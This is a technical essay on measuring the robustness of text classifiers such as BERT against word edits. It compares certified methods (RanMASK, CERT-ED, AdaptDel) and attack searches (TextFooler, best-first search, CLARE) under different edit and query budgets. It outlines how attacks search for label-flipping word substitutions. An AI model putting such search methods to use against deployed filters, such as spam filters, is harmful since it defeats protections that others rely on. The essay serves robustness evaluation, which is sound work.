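In the first row, both methods have a radius of 2, but CERT-ED covers at least 2.5 times as many texts because an edit can also be an insertion or a deletion. An exact count for a 38-word text would give a ratio of about 4. When both radii are 2 for the same text, the texts CERT-ED covers include all those the other method covers, so CERT-ED's guarantee is strictly stronger. However, its accuracy on unaltered texts was slightly lower (93.33% compared with 93.91%).

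On SatNews, the ratio is at least 10^7.67, or about 47 million. Most of this comes from a single edit. For a 385-word article, allowing eight substitutions instead of seven multiplies the number of texts by about 2.4 million, which leaves a factor of about 20 for everything else. The advantage is therefore better described as one more edit than as 47 million times as many texts.

The count also depends on the assumed vocabulary, here 50,265 words. With a vocabulary of 5,000, the eighth substitution would multiply the number of texts by about 240,000 instead of 2.4 million, even though neither classifier's guarantee would change. The proofs don't use a vocabulary. They cover replacing "film" with "fjlm" as well as with "movie", so the number of texts they cover has no natural limit.

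Nearly all the counted texts are nonsense. If about 50 words make sense in each position, only about one in a million texts with two substituted words has a sensible word in both places. Counting only 50 words per position would reduce the SatNews ratio from 47 million to roughly 47,000. A count also gives every text equal weight, whether it contains an ordinary typing error or eight random words.

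The same radius covers more texts when the input is longer. RanMASK has a median radius of 2 on AG-News and, with its best setting, on IMDB. That radius covers 10^12.25 texts on AG-News and 10^14.02 on IMDB. The IMDB count is nearly 60 times as large because the average IMDB review is about six times as long and has more places to make two changes, so the difference is not evidence that the IMDB classifier is more robust.

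A larger set also need not contain the smaller one. On AG-News at 90% strength, RanMASK's median count is about 18,000 times CERT-ED's lower bound, but RanMASK's certificate covers no text with an inserted word. Which certificate is more useful depends on the changes that the classifier will face. Separate radii for separate sets of edits make the choice clearer:

| Allowed edits | RanMASK, median radius | CERT-ED, median radius |
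|---|---|---|
| Substitutions only | 4 | 3 |
| Insertions, deletions and substitutions | 0 | 3 |

RanMASK offers the better guarantee if the only allowed edit is replacing one word with another, as when a spelling corrector chooses the wrong word but never splits or joins words. If a spammer can also add a word to a message, only CERT-ED offers a guarantee.

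## Comparing models when the budget differs

Two testers who allow the same kinds of edits can get different results for the same classifier if they set different limits. The perturbation budget limits how much of a text may change, while the search budget limits the effort that goes into finding a harmful change.

### Counting edits or shares of a text

Two edits change 10% of a 20-word text but only 0.5% of a 385-word article. A budget of 5% of the words allows one edit in the short text and 19 in the article.

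A budget of a fixed number of edits is useful for measuring how many words someone must change to get a different label. It suits spam, because each change makes the spammer's message a little less persuasive. For typing and scanning errors, a fixed share of the text is a suitable budget, since a text ten times as long usually contains about ten times as many errors. This budget measures how dense the errors can become before the label changes.

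Measuring edits as a share of the text instead of a word count can reverse a ranking. At a deletion rate of 90%, CERT-ED has a median certified radius of 3 words on AG-News and 5 on SatNews, but these are 7.9% and 1.3% of the average text in each dataset.

Long texts can be harder to defend than short ones even when attacks may change the same share of words. In *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training*, Ivgi and Berant (2021) let attacks replace up to 10% of a text's words with synonyms. They tested BERT on SST-2, a collection of single sentences from film reviews, and on full IMDB reviews. The sentences average 8.9 words, so an attack could usually replace one. The reviews average 242 words, which allows about 25 replacements. Accuracy fell from 91.9% to 80.5% on the sentences and from 93.4% to 41.2% on the reviews. They estimate that an attack could choose from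 about 28 versions of an average sentence and 10^64 versions of an average review.

A share of the words is rarely a whole number. Zhang and colleagues round it down, while Ivgi and Berant round it up. With a 10% budget, the two rules give:

| Words in the text | Rounded down | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 edits | 1 edit (11%) |
| 11 | 1 edit (9%) | 2 edits (18%) |
| 385 | 38 edits (9.9%) | 39 edits (10.1%) |

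Rounding the number of edits hardly matters for the article, but rounding down leaves the 9-word text untested, and rounding up gives the 11-word text nearly twice the stated share of edits. A tester can avoid both problems by grouping short texts by the actual number of edits.

### Text length and the average curve

The curve for a whole dataset is an average over its texts, so it depends on the mix of lengths. In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues sorted each test set by length, split it into quarters and drew a curve for each quarter. On Yelp reviews, AdaptDel had at most a moderate advantage over CERT-ED and RanMASK in the shorter half and a large one in the longest quarter. On IMDB, the results were mixed in the three shorter quarters, and AdaptDel was clearly better in the longest.

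On LUN, the tuned version, AdaptDel+, did poorly on the shortest quarter of articles and improved as articles got longer. Over all lengths, its mean certified radius is 10.69 words, compared with 4.94 for CERT-ED. Someone who tested both methods only on short articles might still prefer CERT-ED.

The CERT-ED paper has figures for the same kind of split. Huang and colleagues report them as numbers of covered texts, from which a reader can work out the radii. At a 90% deletion rate, CERT-ED's median radius on AG-News is 2 in the shortest quarter, 3 in the middle two and 4 in the longest, although the average length only rises from 27 to 51 words. The published median of 3 therefore describes this particular mix of news items. On IMDB, with 90% of the words masked or deleted, the median radii are:

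| Reviews by length | Average words | RanMASK (substitutions only) | CERT-ED (all edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 92 | 2 | 2 |
| Second quarter | 147 | 2 | 2 |
| Third quarter | 216 | 3 | 2 |
| Longest quarter | 461 | 2 | 3 |
| All reviews | 231 | 2 | 2 |

The last row suggests that the two methods have equal radii throughout, but RanMASK's radius is larger in the third quarter and CERT-ED's is larger in the longest quarter.

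### Curves that cross

A ranking can also depend on which k a paper reports. Suppose two models have these robust accuracies, and that both are at 0% from k = 7 onwards:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 95% | 90% | 75% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Model F | 90% | 70% | 55% | 45% | 35% | 25% | 15% |

Model E is better up to k = 2, and Model F is better from k = 3. A paper that reports only k = 2 and another that reports only k = 3 would recommend different models, though both measurements would be correct.

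Certified accuracy curves cross in practice. On AG-News, CERT-ED labels 95.07% of unaltered texts correctly at a deletion rate of 60% and 91.72% at a rate of 90%. But at the 60% rate it can never certify a text against more than one edit, so its certified accuracy at k = 2 is 0%. At the 90% rate the median radius is 3, so at least half the texts have a radius of 3 or more. Even if these include all the mislabelled texts, certified accuracy at k = 2 and k = 3 is at least 41%.

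The median radius, the largest k that at least half of the texts withstand, is 2 for both Model E and Model F. It does not describe the rest of the curve. On Yelp, Huang and colleagues found that the median guarantee covered no altered texts, so they reported a different point of the distribution.

The mean radius uses the whole curve. With misclassified texts counted as 0, the mean is 2.05 edits for Model E and 2.45 for Model F. But a few texts with very large radii can raise it. On the spam messages, AdaptDel's mean is 6.25 and CERT-ED's is 5.03, but both medians are 6. The mean can also hide a loss of accuracy on unaltered texts. AdaptDel+ more than doubles CERT-ED's mean on LUN, but it mislabels 4.9% of the unaltered articles, compared with 1.8% for CERT-ED.

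The area under the curve, which is also an average number of edits, depends on the largest k included. When the sum runs from k = 1 to k = 3, Model E scores 195 percentage points and Model F scores 170. The models tie at 205 when the sum includes k = 4, and Model F leads when it extends further.

In the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues conclude that no single number can summarise certified accuracy without losing important information, and they print the curves. A tester who needs one number could weight the certified accuracy at each k by how often that many edits are likely. This would still be a simplification, but readers could see and dispute the weights.

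### How long an attack may search

Researchers usually measure the search budget in queries, the number of times the attack runs the classifier. Ivgi and Berant compared several searches with the same allowed edits and query limits, including their own attack, which uses best-first search. It keeps a list of the altered texts it has tried and always continues from the one with the lowest probability for the correct label. If that text leads nowhere, the attack returns to an earlier one. It can therefore find pairs of edits that change the label only together, which a greedy attack misses.

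To save queries, the attack first chooses a position by hiding each word in turn, then tries synonyms only at that position. An average IMDB review has 97 replaceable words with 3.6 synonyms each, so this takes about 101 queries per replacement. A plain greedy search, which tries every synonym at every position, takes about 350 and uses up 2,000 queries after about five replacements.

Which attack looked strongest depended on the query budget. TextFooler flipped the labels of many texts early and then stopped improving, probably because it goes through the ranked words only once, so extra queries help it little. Random sampling also started well but then fell behind. Best-first search took the lead after a few hundred queries and kept flipping more labels.

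Even with the same limit of 2,000 queries, the choice of search can reverse a ranking of models. The next table gives the accuracy of three versions of BERT on IMDB reviews. One had ordinary training. The other two also trained on altered reviews that either random sampling or TextFooler had found:

| Search | Ordinary training | Trained against random sampling | Trained against TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
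| Random sampling | 73.1% | 87.0% | 81.1% |
| TextFooler | 70.2% | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Genetic search | 54.1% | 79.6% | 73.7% |
| Best-first search | 49.9% | 68.5% | 69.7% |

Each of the two specially trained models does better than the other against the search used in its own training. If a review counts as stable only when both TextFooler and best-first search fail, the model trained against random sampling scores 68.5% and the other scores 67.4%. With 1,000 reviews, a difference of 1.1 points is too small to rank them. The ordinary model scores 41.2% on the same measure, almost 9 points below its result under best-first search alone.

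### Time limits that favour slow models

The search budget differed between models in the CERT-ED experiments. On AG-News, RanMASK kept an accuracy of 77.3% under CLARE and CERT-ED kept 67.9%, but CLARE used an average of 4,253 queries against RanMASK and 8,891 against CERT-ED. Huang and colleagues stopped each attack after ten minutes or, for CLARE, 10,000 queries, and counted an attack that ran out of time as a failure. CERT-ED processes texts about three times as fast as RanMASK on average across the datasets, so an attack can try more versions of a text against it in ten minutes.

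The average query counts suggest that the time limit affected the results. An attack stops when it succeeds and keeps going when it fails, so under equal query limits the model that resists more often should usually receive more queries. RanMASK resisted more often but received fewer than half as many queries. Many attacks on it therefore probably ended before searching properly, and its 77.3% could fall with more time.

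The same bias makes some of the other results more convincing. CERT-ED was ahead by 8 to 9 points on AG-News under TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, which had a time limit but no query limit. If CERT-ED's speed also allowed those attacks to make more queries against it, its lead would be the same or larger with equal query budgets.

A later experiment gives an idea of how much a time limit can matter. For the AdaptDel paper, Huang and colleagues attacked the same two methods on IMDB again, with a lower query limit and twelve times as long:

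| CLARE on IMDB | 10 minutes, 10,000 queries | 2 hours, 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 85.5% | 68.0% |
| CERT-ED | 82.3% | 67.5% |

Accuracies were 15 to 18 points lower in the second experiment, which suggests that time was the effective limit in the first. If queries had been the limit, accuracies should have risen. The second experiment used a different sample of only 200 reviews, but the sampling error of about 3 points is too small to explain the drop. RanMASK's lead also nearly disappeared.

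A fairer rule would allow the same number of queries against every model and set the time limit high enough that few attacks reach it. The query limit could rise with text length, since TextFooler needs about 385 queries just to rank the words of an average SatNews article and 38 for an AG-News item. Results at several query limits would show whether the attack was still flipping predictions when it stopped. Even if extra queries flip no more predictions, the model may still be vulnerable to a different search method. On the BoolQ questions, TextFooler left the ordinary model with 67.7% accuracy, while best-first search left it with 50.2%.

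The same number of queries can take very different amounts of computation. In these tests, one query to RanMASK or CERT-ED takes 100 runs of the base classifier, while one query to an unprotected model takes a single run. Queries are the better measure for an attacker who sends messages to somebody else's filter and may be blocked after too many, while computation matters more to an attacker who has a copy of the model. Robustness tests of large language models often have no natural distance limit to hold fixed, and *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for such tests, records queries, time and computation instead.

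Attacks that time out should be counted separately. Suppose a model mislabels 10 of 100 texts before any edits. Of the other 90, an attack succeeds on 30, completes its search without success on 40, and runs out of time on 20. Accuracy under attack is 60% if timeouts count as failed attacks and 40% if they count as successful ones. Publishing both figures lets readers see how much the time limit could have affected the result.

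### What a report should state

Other researchers can compare a result with their own only if the report describes both budgets and the allowed edits. The table lists what they need and applies the list to the attack tests in the AdaptDel paper, which are more fully described than many:

| Item | AdaptDel's attack tests (2025) |
|---|---|
| Unit of counting | Words for the guarantees, none for the attacks' edits |
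| Allowed operations | Described briefly for each of five attacks |
| Source of replacement words | Not listed, left to the named attacks |
| k as a count and as a share | Missing |
| Text lengths | Average for each dataset, not for the 200 texts attacked |
| Accuracy before any edits | Given for each attack |
| Sampling or search method | Five named attacks, run with TextAttack |
| Query limit | 3,000 per text |
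| Treatment of timeouts | Counted as failed attacks after 2 hours, number not given |
| Results for each k, with intervals | Intervals given, results for each k missing |

The denominator is also unclear. Huang and colleagues define robust accuracy as a share of the texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack, but they present the results as accuracy after the attack. Every published figure is a multiple of 0.5%, which is consistent with their having divided by all 200 texts.

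Each test needs its own figure for accuracy before the attack, because smoothed classifiers vote on randomly altered copies of the text, so their accuracy can change between tests. On IMDB, AdaptDel's accuracy before the attacks varied by up to 3 points across the five tests.

Confidence intervals should also account for the fact that perturbations of the same text can give similar results. Zhang and colleagues report that BERT's top explanation word changed in 59.0% of IMDB cases, with a 95% interval from 57.4% to 60.7%. That width is about right for 3,600 independent cases, but these cases are 18 perturbations of each of 200 reviews. If all the perturbations of a review always gave the same result, the correct interval would be about four times as wide.

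AdaptDel's attack tests don't report edit distance, which is their most serious omission. TextFooler reduced CERT-ED's accuracy on IMDB to 53.0%, but a reader can't tell whether it usually changed three words or thirty, so the result can't be plotted on the same axis as CERT-ED's certified radii. The attack program already has the original and altered versions of every text it caused the model to misclassify. Computing the distance between them would need no further queries and would replace the single percentage with an upper bound on robust accuracy at each edit distance k.
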